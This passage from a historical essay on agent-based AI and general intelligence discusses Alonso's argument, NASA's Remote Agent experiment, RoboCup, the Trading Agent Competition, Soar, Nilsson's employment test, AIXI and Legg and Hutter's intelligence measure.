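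At the end of the chapter, Alonso still mentions general competence, reporting that experts shared a feeling, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of *AI Magazine*, that AI needed to get back to it. But his claims are milder than in 2002, when he contended that AI research should focus on agents. In 2014 he wrote that agents "may provide us" with what the field needed to realise its original goal.

The chapter no longer gives generality a separate place. Its three principles are autonomous, adaptive and social behaviour, and it mentions generality under adaptive behaviour. Alonso also lowered his standard for intelligence. An agent should still perform well in an environment other than the one its designers had in mind, but this environment is now "in some ways similar to" the original. The new standard is more realistic, but a specialised program can meet it more easily. For example, a spam filter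 that adjusts to a new user's mail would seem to meet it.

The social part grew considerably. Alonso explained how agents with different owners might negotiate, and why game theory does not settle what they should do. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each serve six months if both stay silent and five years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by testifying. Both testifying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice, but both serve much longer than if both had stayed silent.

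Agents can sometimes do better if they exchange reasons as well as offers. In Alonso's example, one agent has a picture to hang, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, while another has a mirror to hang and the only nail. The first asks for the nail, and the second refuses. If the protocol allows only offers and refusals, the negotiation ends there. If the second agent can explain that it needs the nail to hang the mirror, the first can point out that a screw would work just as well. They then trade the nail for the screw and screwdriver, and both succeed. This type of protocol helps only if the agents know what nails and screws are for, either because somebody supplied that knowledge or because they learned it.

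The most important addition was reinforcement learning. Alonso had a particular interest in it: IGI Global's *Eduardo Alonso*, a short profile, describes him as an expert on the connections between machine learning and animal learning. In 2002 he had insisted that agents must learn, and now he explained a way for them to do it. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody supplies the correct action, and an action may affect every later state and reward as well as the next one. Its task is to find a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, with the highest expected value of

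*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the next one, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a robot can pick up an object worth 5 points now, or leave it and reach one worth 10 points three steps later. If *γ* is 0.9, the later object counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the robot should leave the first one. If *γ* is 0.7, the later object counts for only 3.43, and the robot should take the 5 points.

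Reinforcement learning partly answers the objection that a requirement is not a method. It works on any problem that can be described by states, actions and rewards, and Alonso listed successes in robotics, games, finance and several other areas. It also fits his picture of an agent better than most earlier techniques do, because the agent improves by acting in its environment, without needing a model of the environment or examples of correct behaviour.

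Other agents make learning much harder. Alonso described two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must swerve to avoid a collision. They pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right. If one driver always swerves left, the other can soon learn to do the same. But if both are learning, both may switch sides after a collision and collide again. Most researchers had taken the simplest approach, which was to let each agent learn as though it were alone. Alonso thought it implausible that agents could learn efficient policies that way. Having them learn Nash equilibria also had problems, since a game may have several equilibria, or one that is bad for everybody.

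Even a single agent that learned well would not necessarily be general. A policy learned from rewards maps situations to actions, so what it learns can be hard to transfer, a weakness Alonso saw in reactive systems. A robot that has learned by trial and error to deliver parcels in one building may have to start again in the next, and if its owner wants it to water the plants, somebody has to define a new reward.

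## What working agents of the period showed (1997 to 2003)

Alonso could cite agents that already worked, including NASA's Remote Agent and the football-playing robots of RoboCup. The Trading Agent Competition tested agents in a simulated electronic market, which was closer to the internet setting he had in mind. Two questions matter in each case: how much the agent decided for itself, and whether it was competent at anything beyond the job it was built for.

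### Remote Agent

In the 1990s, a large team on Earth normally controlled a spacecraft by writing and checking a list of commands with exact times. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes an approach in which operators instead tell the spacecraft what to achieve and software on board works out the commands. NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built this software, Remote Agent, and tested it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe for trying out new technologies.

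Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the goals for the flight came down to two. The spacecraft had to spend an hour a day working out its position from pictures of asteroids, and run its ion engine for at most twelve hours. Remote Agent had four main modules:

- **Mission manager:** it stores the goals for the whole mission and selects those for the next few days.
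- **Planner:** it turns the selected goals into a schedule of tasks, using a model of the spacecraft.
- **Executive:** it breaks each task into commands, sends them, and checks that they have worked.
- **Fault diagnosis:** a module called Livingstone works out which parts have failed and suggests repairs.

This is a hybrid design like 3T, with a slow planner above a fast executive. For example, in the planner's model, finding the spacecraft's position requires pictures of asteroids, so the planner queries the navigation software for suitable asteroids and schedules a camera task for each. The model also requires the camera to point at the asteroid, so if the spacecraft faces another way, the planner adds a turn. Other rules limit how tasks can overlap. For instance, running the engine takes 2,416 watts, and the spacecraft must hold a constant direction throughout.

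Livingstone has a simple model of each component. A switch's possible states include on, off, stuck on and stuck off, and each implies certain sensor readings. Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of states that fits all the readings. For example, the executive may turn a device off while the switch's sensor still reads "on". If current is still flowing, the switch has probably failed. If the current has stopped, the sensor is more likely to have failed. Every component that can fail also has an "unknown" state that fits any reading, so Livingstone can conclude that a part has failed even when it fails in a way nobody foresaw.

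### A camera that would not switch off

The team could not count on a real breakdown during the test, so it simulated failures by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. The first simulated failure was in the camera's power switch:

1. The plan called for switching the camera off after it had photographed the asteroids, and the executive sent the command.
2. Livingstone's model predicted that the sensors would show the camera off. They showed it on, so Livingstone inferred a fault and suggested a repair, such as sending the command again.
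3. The executive tried repeatedly without success. Livingstone then concluded that the switch was permanently stuck and had no more repairs to suggest.
4. The executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state, and sent the planner a description of the spacecraft's condition, including the stuck switch.
5. The planner made a new plan for the remaining goals with the camera left on, allowing for the power it would use. The executive then ended the standby and began the new plan.

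If one of the repeated commands had worked, the executive would have carried on with the original plan, which left some spare time for small problems. A conventional spacecraft usually had to wait for people on Earth to deal with a fault, except during a few critical manoeuvres.

### The flight

The team originally prepared two test runs. The first, meant to build confidence, would last 12 hours, use a plan made on Earth and leave the ion engine off. The second would last 6 days and test everything, including planning on board. In March 1999 the mission's managers decided that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because they were concerned about the effect on its temperature, and that the engine should run for only about twelve hours. The team responded by planning a 2-day run in which the simulated switch failure kept the camera on throughout. An unrelated spacecraft fault then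 used up much of the experiment's time, so the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour run.

The 2-day run began on 17 May. Almost at once, the planner's search went differently than it had in ground tests. The team later found that the spacecraft's asteroid file differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Remote Agent then dealt with the camera failure, photographed asteroids and started the engine. The next morning it failed to turn the engine off. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team stopped the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives met.

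The cause was a timing error in the executive. Two of its tasks ran at the same time and woke each other with signals. One task checked whether a new signal had arrived and, if not, went to sleep until the next one. During the flight, a signal arrived between the check and the sleep. The task missed it and went to sleep, and the other task waited indefinitely for an answer. The programmers should have made the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

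This error is very hard to find by testing because it occurs only with unlucky timing. It had not appeared in about 3,000 earlier runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). But two years earlier, other NASA researchers had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they used a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code. The Remote Agent programmers wrote the faulty section after that study had ended, and nobody checked it in the same way. After the flight, Havelund's group received the executive's code without being told where the bug was, and found the bug over a weekend.

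JPL's press statement credits Remote Agent with helping to diagnose its own bug, and quotes a team member who recalled it "providing a list of possible reasons". Nayak and colleagues describe a more ordinary investigation, in which engineers sent low-level commands to get more information and traced the error to the code. Livingstone could not have found the bug by its usual method, because its models covered switches, valves, thrusters and other hardware, but not the executive's program.

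The team wrote a correction, but the managers thought it had not been tested enough and decided not to send it to the spacecraft. They accepted a new 6-hour run, which the team designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. They judged that the bug was very unlikely to recur in a run that short.

On 21 May Remote Agent handled three more simulated failures. It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, diagnosed a fault in a sensor rather than in the device it measured, and switched to another set of thrusters when one stuck shut. A real problem also occurred when a message about the engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, leaving it with an incorrect record of the engine's state. The error was harmless, and the run met the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives.

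### How general was Remote Agent?

Remote Agent chose its own tasks, their timing and any repairs, and it could drop low-priority goals that it had no time for. However, people had set the goals, and Remote Agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems. The ordinary flight software ran the others and could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. NASA had chosen Remote Agent in 1995 as part of the mission's main software, but in 1997 the agency reduced its role to an experiment of at most six days.

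It also had very little computing power. The spacecraft's processor ran at 20 megahertz, and Remote Agent could use up to 45 per cent of it, along with 32 of the 128 megabytes of memory. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan of 15 to 25 activities. This was acceptable for a spacecraft cruising through space, but Bernard and colleagues considered the planner unsuitable for jobs that needed a new plan within seconds or a few minutes.

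The reasoning programs were general, and Bernard and colleagues expected later missions to use them unchanged, with a new model of each spacecraft. This separation of program from model resembles the one that let Stanford researchers replace MYCIN's medical rules, and it is probably the best evidence that an agent's abilities could transfer to new work. But the planner also needed hand-written search advice that depended on the model.

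The change from six days to two showed how fragile this arrangement could be. The longer schedule left spare time between tasks, so the planner rarely had to undo a decision. In the shorter one it often did, and it sometimes failed to find a plan in time. The testers had also assumed that a turn would take no more than 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The team therefore had to design the two-day run to avoid the difficult combinations. Even then, its tests indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of the moments when it might have to start a new plan. Chapman had called it an empirical question whether practical planning problems would be hard, and for this planner a modest change in the schedule made them hard.

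The team filed 580 reports of bugs and other problems between April 1997 and April 1999, of which 233 concerned the planner. About 45 per cent of those 233 were about the planner's model of Deep Space 1, and fewer than 10 per cent were about the general search program. Specialists in AI had to write the models. Bernard and colleagues called writing the file of goals a "black art" that only one or two people on the team had mastered. Much of the work therefore went into parts that the next mission would have to write again.

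### What became of its parts

Remote Agent, including an early prototype, had cost about $8 million by June 1999. NASA then began rewriting Remote Agent's modules in more widely used programming languages. NASA also planned to test Livingstone on two experimental space vehicles, the X-34 and X-37, but cancelled those programmes before the tests flew.

A later version of Livingstone flew on the satellite Earth Observing One. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* describes how it looked for faults while another system, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, did the planning. The flight is good evidence that the diagnosis method was reusable, though it again needed a model of the new spacecraft.

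Staff on the ground used a program called MAPGEN to plan the activities of NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. It combined a planner with an existing program for editing plans by hand. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, describe it as one of the mission's critical tools, used to build a plan for each rover every Martian day. According to SpaceNews, an earlier version of the planner had flown in the Remote Agent experiment, yet MAPGEN still took three years to develop.

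In MAPGEN, part of an agent became, in Nilsson's terms, a very useful tool. The planner, which had earlier controlled a spacecraft, now worked with people, suggesting and checking plans that they could change.

### RoboCup

In 1993 Alan Mackworth proposed robot football as a challenge for AI. A robot footballer sees only part of the field, its sensors and motors are imprecise, and the ball keeps moving while the robot decides what to do. A chess program, by contrast, has complete information about the board, and its moves always have the intended effect.

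The first RoboCup took place in Nagoya, Japan, in August 1997, with 35 teams from 12 countries. By 1999 there were 90 teams from 30 countries. The organisers' long-term goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the best human team by 2050. The early competitions were much more modest:

| League | Players | Particular difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Programs in a simulated match | Each program controls one player and has only limited communication with its teammates |
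| Small-size | Teams of five small wheeled robots | One computer may control the whole team, but it has to track fast play |
| Mid-size | Larger wheeled robots | The robots have to find the ball and each other with their own sensors |
| Legged | Sony's four-legged robots | Every team has the same hardware, so only the software differs |

In *Multiagent Competitions and Research*, Peter Stone (2003) drew lessons from his experience as a RoboCup organiser and successful competitor. The winners of the simulation and small-size leagues in 1997 had the best low-level skills, such as sensing the ball and moving accurately. Clever tactics were useless to a team whose players could not reach the ball. By 1998 several teams had similar skills, so Stone expected more general abilities, such as strategy and teamwork, to decide later competitions. Teams in the simulation league also shared parts of their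 code, which let newcomers start with working skills.

In Stone's method, layered learning, a player first learns a simple skill, such as intercepting a moving ball, and then uses it while learning a harder one, such as judging whether a pass will succeed. The method could apply wherever a complex task builds on simpler ones, but for each new task somebody would have to choose the layers, and the agent would have to learn the skills from the beginning.

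Other researchers found fewer general lessons. *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* says that few RoboCup researchers had drawn lessons that applied outside football. *On being a teammate* makes the same criticism and tries to draw such lessons from ISIS97 and ISIS98, two teams that had finished in the top four of the simulation league.

*Performance Competitions as Research Infrastructure* provides the strongest evidence. It tested how well 30 teams coped with changes to their operating environment. The teams had specialised so much that they could not handle even changes that should have helped them. From one year to the next, they also improved more in performance than in robustness, although the organisers had named robustness as a key challenge.

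This result is strong evidence against Stone's hope that repeating the competition would reward general solutions. The agents were autonomous, reactive and social, but they did poorly by Alonso's standard of coping with an environment their designers did not have in mind.

RoboCup did succeed as a way to organise research. Stone observes that the competition's deadlines forced teams to build complete agents, and so to solve problems they might otherwise have overlooked. AIhub's *RoboCup and its role in the history and future of AI* (2021) credits RoboCup with inspiring hundreds of papers and theses, and several other competitions.

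### The Trading Agent Competition

One of those competitions was the Trading Agent Competition, or TAC. Researchers from the University of Michigan and North Carolina State University organised the first in 2000 because they wanted a common test for agents that buy and sell in electronic markets. It had 16 agents from 6 countries.

In the 2001 version, eight agents compete in a game that lasts twelve minutes. Each is a travel agent with eight clients who want to visit Tampa, Florida, during the same five days. The clients differ in their preferred dates, how much they would value the better of two hotels, and which entertainments they like. The agent has to put together their trips from 28 auctions, which follow three sets of rules:

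- **Flights:** tickets never run out. Every 24 to 32 seconds, each price may fall by up to $10 or rise by an amount whose limit usually grows during the game, so waiting tends to cost money.
- **Hotel rooms:** each hotel has 16 rooms a night. The 16 highest bids win, and every winner pays the sixteenth-highest bid. From the fourth minute, one auction chosen at random closes every minute.
- **Entertainment:** each agent starts with some tickets and can trade them with the others at any time.

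A client's trip is worth

1000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + entertainment bonus

The travel penalty is $100 for each day by which the arrival or departure differs from the client's wishes. In one of Stone's examples, a client wants to stay from day 1 to day 3 and values the better hotel at $125 and alligator wrestling at $113. The agent books both but sends the client home a day early, so the trip is worth $1,000 − $100 + $125 + $113 = $1,138. The agent's score is the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent, so a shorter trip can be the better choice if another night would cost more than $100.

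The task is difficult because the purchases depend on each other. A flight is worthless without a room for every night of the stay, and there are only 32 rooms a night for all 64 clients. An agent that buys flights early pays less for them but may not get the rooms it needs, while one that waits for the hotel auctions to close will probably pay more for flights.

### What won the trading games

In the first competition, the agents differed most in how well they assigned flights, rooms and tickets to clients. By 2001 many teams had solved this problem optimally with methods that others had published the year before, so success depended more on predicting prices and deciding when to buy.

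One strategy from 2000 shows how much an agent's success depended on its competitors. An agent could bid far more than it expected to pay for a room, because the price was only the sixteenth-highest bid. This worked well when few agents did it, but once there were sixteen very high bids for the same rooms, the price was also very high. In the qualifying round 14 per cent of the agents used a high-bidding strategy, and by the finals 58 per cent did. The share changed because developers studied each other's agents between games and rewrote their own. Although the agents ran without human help during each game, their developers did much of the work of adapting them to a changing market.

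In 2001, livingagents finished first and Stone's ATTac second. ATTac used data from earlier games to predict a range of closing prices for each hotel, and it revised its predictions and bids during play. The winner was much less flexible. It used average hotel prices from earlier games to choose complete trips at the start, bought the flights immediately, bid very high for the rooms it needed, and kept to its choices.

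This result counts against the claim that a changing, social environment requires a flexible agent. The environment changed, but past games had made it predictable enough for a fixed plan to win. The plan also relied on other agents bidding differently. If every agent had bid as livingagents did, hotel prices would have risen far above the averages the plan used.

TAC was also much tidier than the internet. Its agents had different owners and competing interests, as in Jennings's description of an open network, but the organisers had fixed the goods, the auctions and the format of every message. Agents never had to work out what a hotel was or respond to a hotel cancelling a booking. The competition also did not quickly change real markets. In *Competitive Benchmarking*, Ketter and Symeonidis (2012) judged that AI was still used only to a limited extent in real trading, and attributed this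 to proprietary markets, which prevented researchers from comparing methods openly.

### What carried over from one domain to another

The most reusable results were general algorithms and ways of organising an agent. Later missions used Remote Agent's planner, its diagnosis program, and the idea of keeping a program's reasoning separate from its model of the spacecraft. Remote Agent was a success for researchers who wanted agents to bring AI's subfields together, because it combined planning, execution and diagnosis on a working spacecraft.

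These projects also produced practical lessons for later ones. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues recommended checking the general programs with mathematical methods, because later missions could share the cost. They also wanted tools that would let spacecraft engineers write the models themselves. TAC's organisers drew on what RoboCup's organisers and competitors had learned about running a contest that produced research.

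None of these agents could apply what it had learned or been given in one domain to another, an ability Alonso's argument required. People had to write a new model for each spacecraft, new skills for each type of robot and new bidding rules for each market. When the organisers of TAC changed the closing times of the hotel auctions in 2001, even experienced teams had to revise their strategies.

Designers could apply their experience of building football-playing agents to a travel market, but they had to write new agents to do it. At least six of the 19 entries in the 2001 trading competition involved people or institutions that had taken part in RoboCup. Stone and Klaus Dorer had worked on the top two teams in RoboCup's simulation league in 1999, and two years later they worked on the top two trading agents, ATTac and livingagents.

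## Other arguments for building whole agents (2000 to 2007)

Around the time of Alonso's essay, other researchers also concluded that AI should build complete agents, but few of them based their arguments on the internet. They wanted a convenient environment for research, a unified theory of the mind, a way to measure progress, or a mathematical definition of intelligence. Their work is relevant to the weakest step in Alonso's argument, which is the move from an agent that does its own job well to one that could also do other jobs.

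### Computer games as an environment

In *Human-Level AI's Killer Application* (2001), John Laird of the University of Michigan and Michael van Lent proposed developing human-level AI in interactive computer games. They observed that few people were working directly on human-level AI, although it was a fundamental goal of the field. Games already had complex, realistic worlds with roles for intelligent characters. An action game, for example, needs enemies that can set an ambush, and a strategy game needs an opponent that can run an army. Researchers could also proceed in small steps, because even a slightly cleverer character would improve a game.

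Laird and van Lent, like Alonso, argued from both a market for agents and an environment that demands many abilities at once. Games were as cheap to work in as Etzioni's software environments, but they also gave agents bodies that moved through space, and an agent's mistakes harmed nobody.

The market did not develop as they expected. They wrote that "the graphics race seems to have run its course" and that better AI was becoming the point of comparison between games. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1* concludes that this prediction "didn't quite work out". One likely reason is that a game's designers control the whole world and can make a character seem clever without making it intelligent. A strategy game can give its computer player extra money or a view of the entire map, which is much easier than making it reason better. Factories had similarly been arranged to suit simple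 robots.

### Cognitive architectures

Laird's game-playing agent, the Quakebot, ran on Soar, a cognitive architecture that he, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom had developed in the 1980s. A cognitive architecture is the part of an agent that stays the same from task to task: its memories, the form in which it stores knowledge, and the processes that use and change that knowledge.

In 1973 Newell had given the main reason for building such systems, when he warned psychologists that "you can't play 20 questions with nature and win". They were settling one small question after another about topics such as memory and attention, and he doubted the answers would ever add up to a theory of the mind. Writing in *AI Magazine* in 2006, Pat Langley made a similar complaint about AI. Researchers studied language, vision and planning in separate subfields and seldom considered how these abilities would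 interact. Langley thought cognitive architectures were an important path to general intelligent systems because they force a designer to make the abilities work together.

The Quakebot shows how Soar does this. It played Quake II, a game in which players hunt each other through rooms and corridors. A typical cycle might run like this:

1. Data from the game enters the bot's working memory as facts. An enemy is in the next room, the bot's health is low, and there is a health pack to the left.
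2. Every rule whose conditions match the facts takes effect. Some rules add conclusions, such as that the bot would probably lose a fight. Others propose operators, in this case attacking or fetching the health pack.
3. More rules compare the proposals. One of them prefers the health pack when health is low.
4. A fixed procedure uses these preferences to select one operator.
5. The rules for that operator send commands to the game, and the cycle starts again with the new situation.

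Sometimes the rules do not determine what to do next, a situation Soar's designers called an impasse. The system then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse and runs the same cycle on that subgoal.

Laird used impasses to let the bot anticipate its enemies. When an enemy turns and leaves and the bot has no rule that predicts where it is going, the bot reaches an impasse, and Soar creates a subgoal. In the subgoal, the bot takes the enemy's position and health as its own and applies its usual tactical rules. If those rules would send it to a nearby health pack, it predicts that the enemy will go there, so it can get there first and wait. Through a form of learning called chunking, Soar then finds the facts the prediction depended on and stores them with the prediction as a new rule, which lets the bot make the same prediction immediately the next time.

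The bot's abilities all use one memory, so a rule it learns while predicting an enemy's move is available for everything else it does. Brooks's layers had no shared memory. But chunking mostly makes an agent faster at reaching conclusions that its existing rules already imply, and Laird's group had written several hundred rules about Quake for the bot to start with. Like the reasoning programs in Remote Agent, Soar was general in that people could use it for another task once they had supplied the knowledge.

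### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson, who had called for habile systems in 1995, returned to the subject ten years later in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" (Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage). To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. The full list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

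Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), a survey of definitions, ranks the test as more demanding than asking a robot to earn a university degree.

The employment test measures general competence better than success on the internet does, because a system cannot score well by suiting one environment. But a collection of 1,500 specialised programs could pass even if none of them could do a second job. Nilsson ruled this out by opposing the use of special-purpose systems to reach the goal. He wanted one *educable* system, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. It would start with minimal but still extensive built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

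This goes beyond his 1995 proposal, because an educable system learns the job itself, as a new employee does, while a habile system learns to use tools that somebody still has to make.

### The movement for artificial general intelligence

Other researchers organised outside mainstream AI. In *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin gave this work its name, often shortened to AGI, and defined it by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Pei Wang of Temple University, who took part in the movement and keeps a history of it, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007) that Goertzel and Pennachin began compiling their book in 2001 and that around 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. The participants disagreed about what AGI was and how to achieve it, but agreed that researchers should study intelligence as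 a whole. Wang and Goertzel explained that "general" meant having "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not already being able to solve every problem.

*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) also put learning at the centre. Peter Voss, who ran a company called Adaptive A.I., thought general intelligence should be judged by a system's ability to acquire knowledge and skills, regardless of what it already had. In one test he planned, a program would watch over a building through video monitors. It would learn what was normal by watching, learn minor disturbances from examples, and treat everything else as serious. If moved to a different building, it would have to learn the new one in the same way, without a programmer. Agents of the period usually failed when moved to a new setting like this.

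Voss held that an intelligent system had to sense and act continuously. He argued that when people select and format a program's data beforehand, some of the intelligence is in the people, not the software. This is a more direct reason for building agents than Alonso's. An agent that has to find its own data must decide what is relevant, which is one of the tasks a specialised program leaves to its users.

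Voss also had a commercial argument. Companies were paying for a separate system in each domain, whereas the builders of a general system could solve the hard problems once. As an invented example, suppose a specialised program takes 20 person-years to write, while a general system takes 10,000 to build and one more to teach each job. Automating all 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list would take 30,000 person-years with specialised programs and 11,500 with the general system. But the general system takes less work only for someone who wants more than 526 jobs done. For a customer with one job, it would take 10,001 person-years, compared with 20 for a specialised program. This suggests why individual customers would keep buying narrow programs even if general ones were the better investment for society. The example also assumes that somebody knows how to build the general system.

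In his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection from the 2006 workshop, Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing and that designs were becoming practical. The experiments were still very simple. In one, researchers used rewards to teach part of Novamente, Goertzel's own system, to play fetch in a simulated world.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter set out to define the best possible general agent, whether or not researchers could build it. His paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined two existing theories. Decision theory identifies the best action for an agent that knows the true probabilities of what its environment will do. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers prediction when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter called the resulting agent AIXI.

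AIXI starts with every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count more. After each action, it discards the programs that would have produced a different observation or reward. To choose its next action, it calculates how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each remaining program, averages the results by weight, and takes the first action of the course with the highest average.

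In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. He acknowledged that it is more a definition than an algorithm, since no computer can run it. He had designed a version that could run, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each a time limit *t*. Choosing each action takes it time on the order of *t* × 2ˡ. If *l* is 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, then 2ˡ has 302 digits. Chapman's results on planning had shown a similar conflict between generality and speed.

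### A measure of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this theory into a measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
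- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
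- Υ(*π*), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

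Now suppose that *E* contains only two environments. One is a game from the paper, in which the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round. In round *k* it earns 2⁻ᵏ if its choice differs from the previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate. The other is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. Suppose the shortest programs for them are 5 and 15 bits long, although real ones would be much longer. A simple learner earns nothing in the first three rounds of the first game, then finds the pattern and earns 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. It always loses at chess. A chess computer always wins at chess but earns nothing in the first game.

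| | Alternating game | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/32 | 1/32,768 | |
| Reward of simple learner | 1/8 | 0 | 1/256 |
| Reward of chess computer | 0 | 1 | 1/32,768 |

The simple learner scores 128 times as high as the chess computer. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below very basic learning programs for the same reason. They observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A chess program can be boundedly optimal and still score very low on this measure.

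### Why nobody can calculate the measure

Υ cannot be computed because *K* cannot. Proving that a program is the shortest for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some may run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing an agent in randomly generated environments, but left this for later work.

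The measure also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used for the programs. A language with a built-in command for chess would make the description of chess very short. If this reversed the lengths in the example, so that chess took 5 bits and the alternating game 15, the chess computer would score 1/32 and the learner 1/262,144, making the chess computer 8,192 times as intelligent by this measure.

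A theorem limits this effect by showing that, for any two reference machines, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate the other. But even the ten-bit difference in the example changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter proposed using only simple reference machines and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they conceded that nobody had an elegant solution. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a bad choice can make even AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that the measure is subjective.

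The preference for simplicity is also open to question, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. One practical difficulty is that the environments people care about are complicated. If describing an office building takes 1,000 bits more than describing the alternating game, the building's weight in the score is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. An agent could fail in every office building in the world and lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter would reply that an agent with a very high score must also do reasonably well in many complex environments. That seems plausible, but those environments might not include offices. The employment test is a much more useful guide for someone building Nilsson's office robot.

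### How much to build in

All these authors wanted agents that learn, but they disagreed about what an agent should start with. AIXI starts with only a preference for short programs, and so would need an impossible amount of computation. Voss wanted a small set of basic abilities. He thought much of the work on huge knowledge databases would be wasted if AGI was possible, because an AGI could collect the knowledge itself. Nilsson wanted to build in more than Voss did. Soar's users wrote most of an agent's knowledge by hand.

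In a chapter of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Eric Baum argued that people can work out how to solve a new kind of problem only if they already have enough guidance, much of which evolution supplied. He also suggested that human intelligence is not really general. If Baum was right, an educable program would need a lot of guidance built in, and its builders would have to find out what evolution had given people.

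Researchers also disagreed about whether limits on computing power belong in the definition of intelligence. Russell's bounded optimality had made the machine's limits part of the definition of a good agent. Legg and Hutter left them out, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Wang defined intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and his reasoning system, NARS, worked on that assumption. His view fits the problem Alonso described better, since an agent on a changing network never has enough time or information.

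### Whether to imitate people

Newell wanted architectures to explain human thought, so he saw resemblance to people as evidence of success. Game designers had a commercial reason to want it, because an opponent that reacts instantly and never misses is no fun to play against. Researchers tested versions of the Quakebot for how human they seemed as well as for how well they played.

Voss saw no need to copy the brain and, like Hayes and Ford, made the comparison with aircraft and birds. He thought researchers should first aim for an animal's level of learning and leave language, formal logic and robotics for later, because he believed the step from higher animals to people required only modest changes in structure. Legg and Hutter did not want their measure to favour humans. They were unsure that a person would score highly on it, because much of the brain specialises in handling information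 from human senses.

Nilsson took a position between these. His test uses human jobs but does not require a machine to do them in a human way. This seems the most sensible choice for anyone who wants general competence in the founders' sense, which always concerned the problems people can solve.

### One agent or several

Alonso recommended dividing large problems among specialised agents, but the other authors mostly wanted a single agent with closely connected abilities. Langley contrasted cognitive architectures with multi-agent systems, in which developers build the parts separately and have them communicate by messages. In a cognitive architecture, the parts share memories and forms of knowledge, so each part limits how the others can work. Voss complained that designs made of loosely coupled agents often learned poorly or put too much effort into communication.

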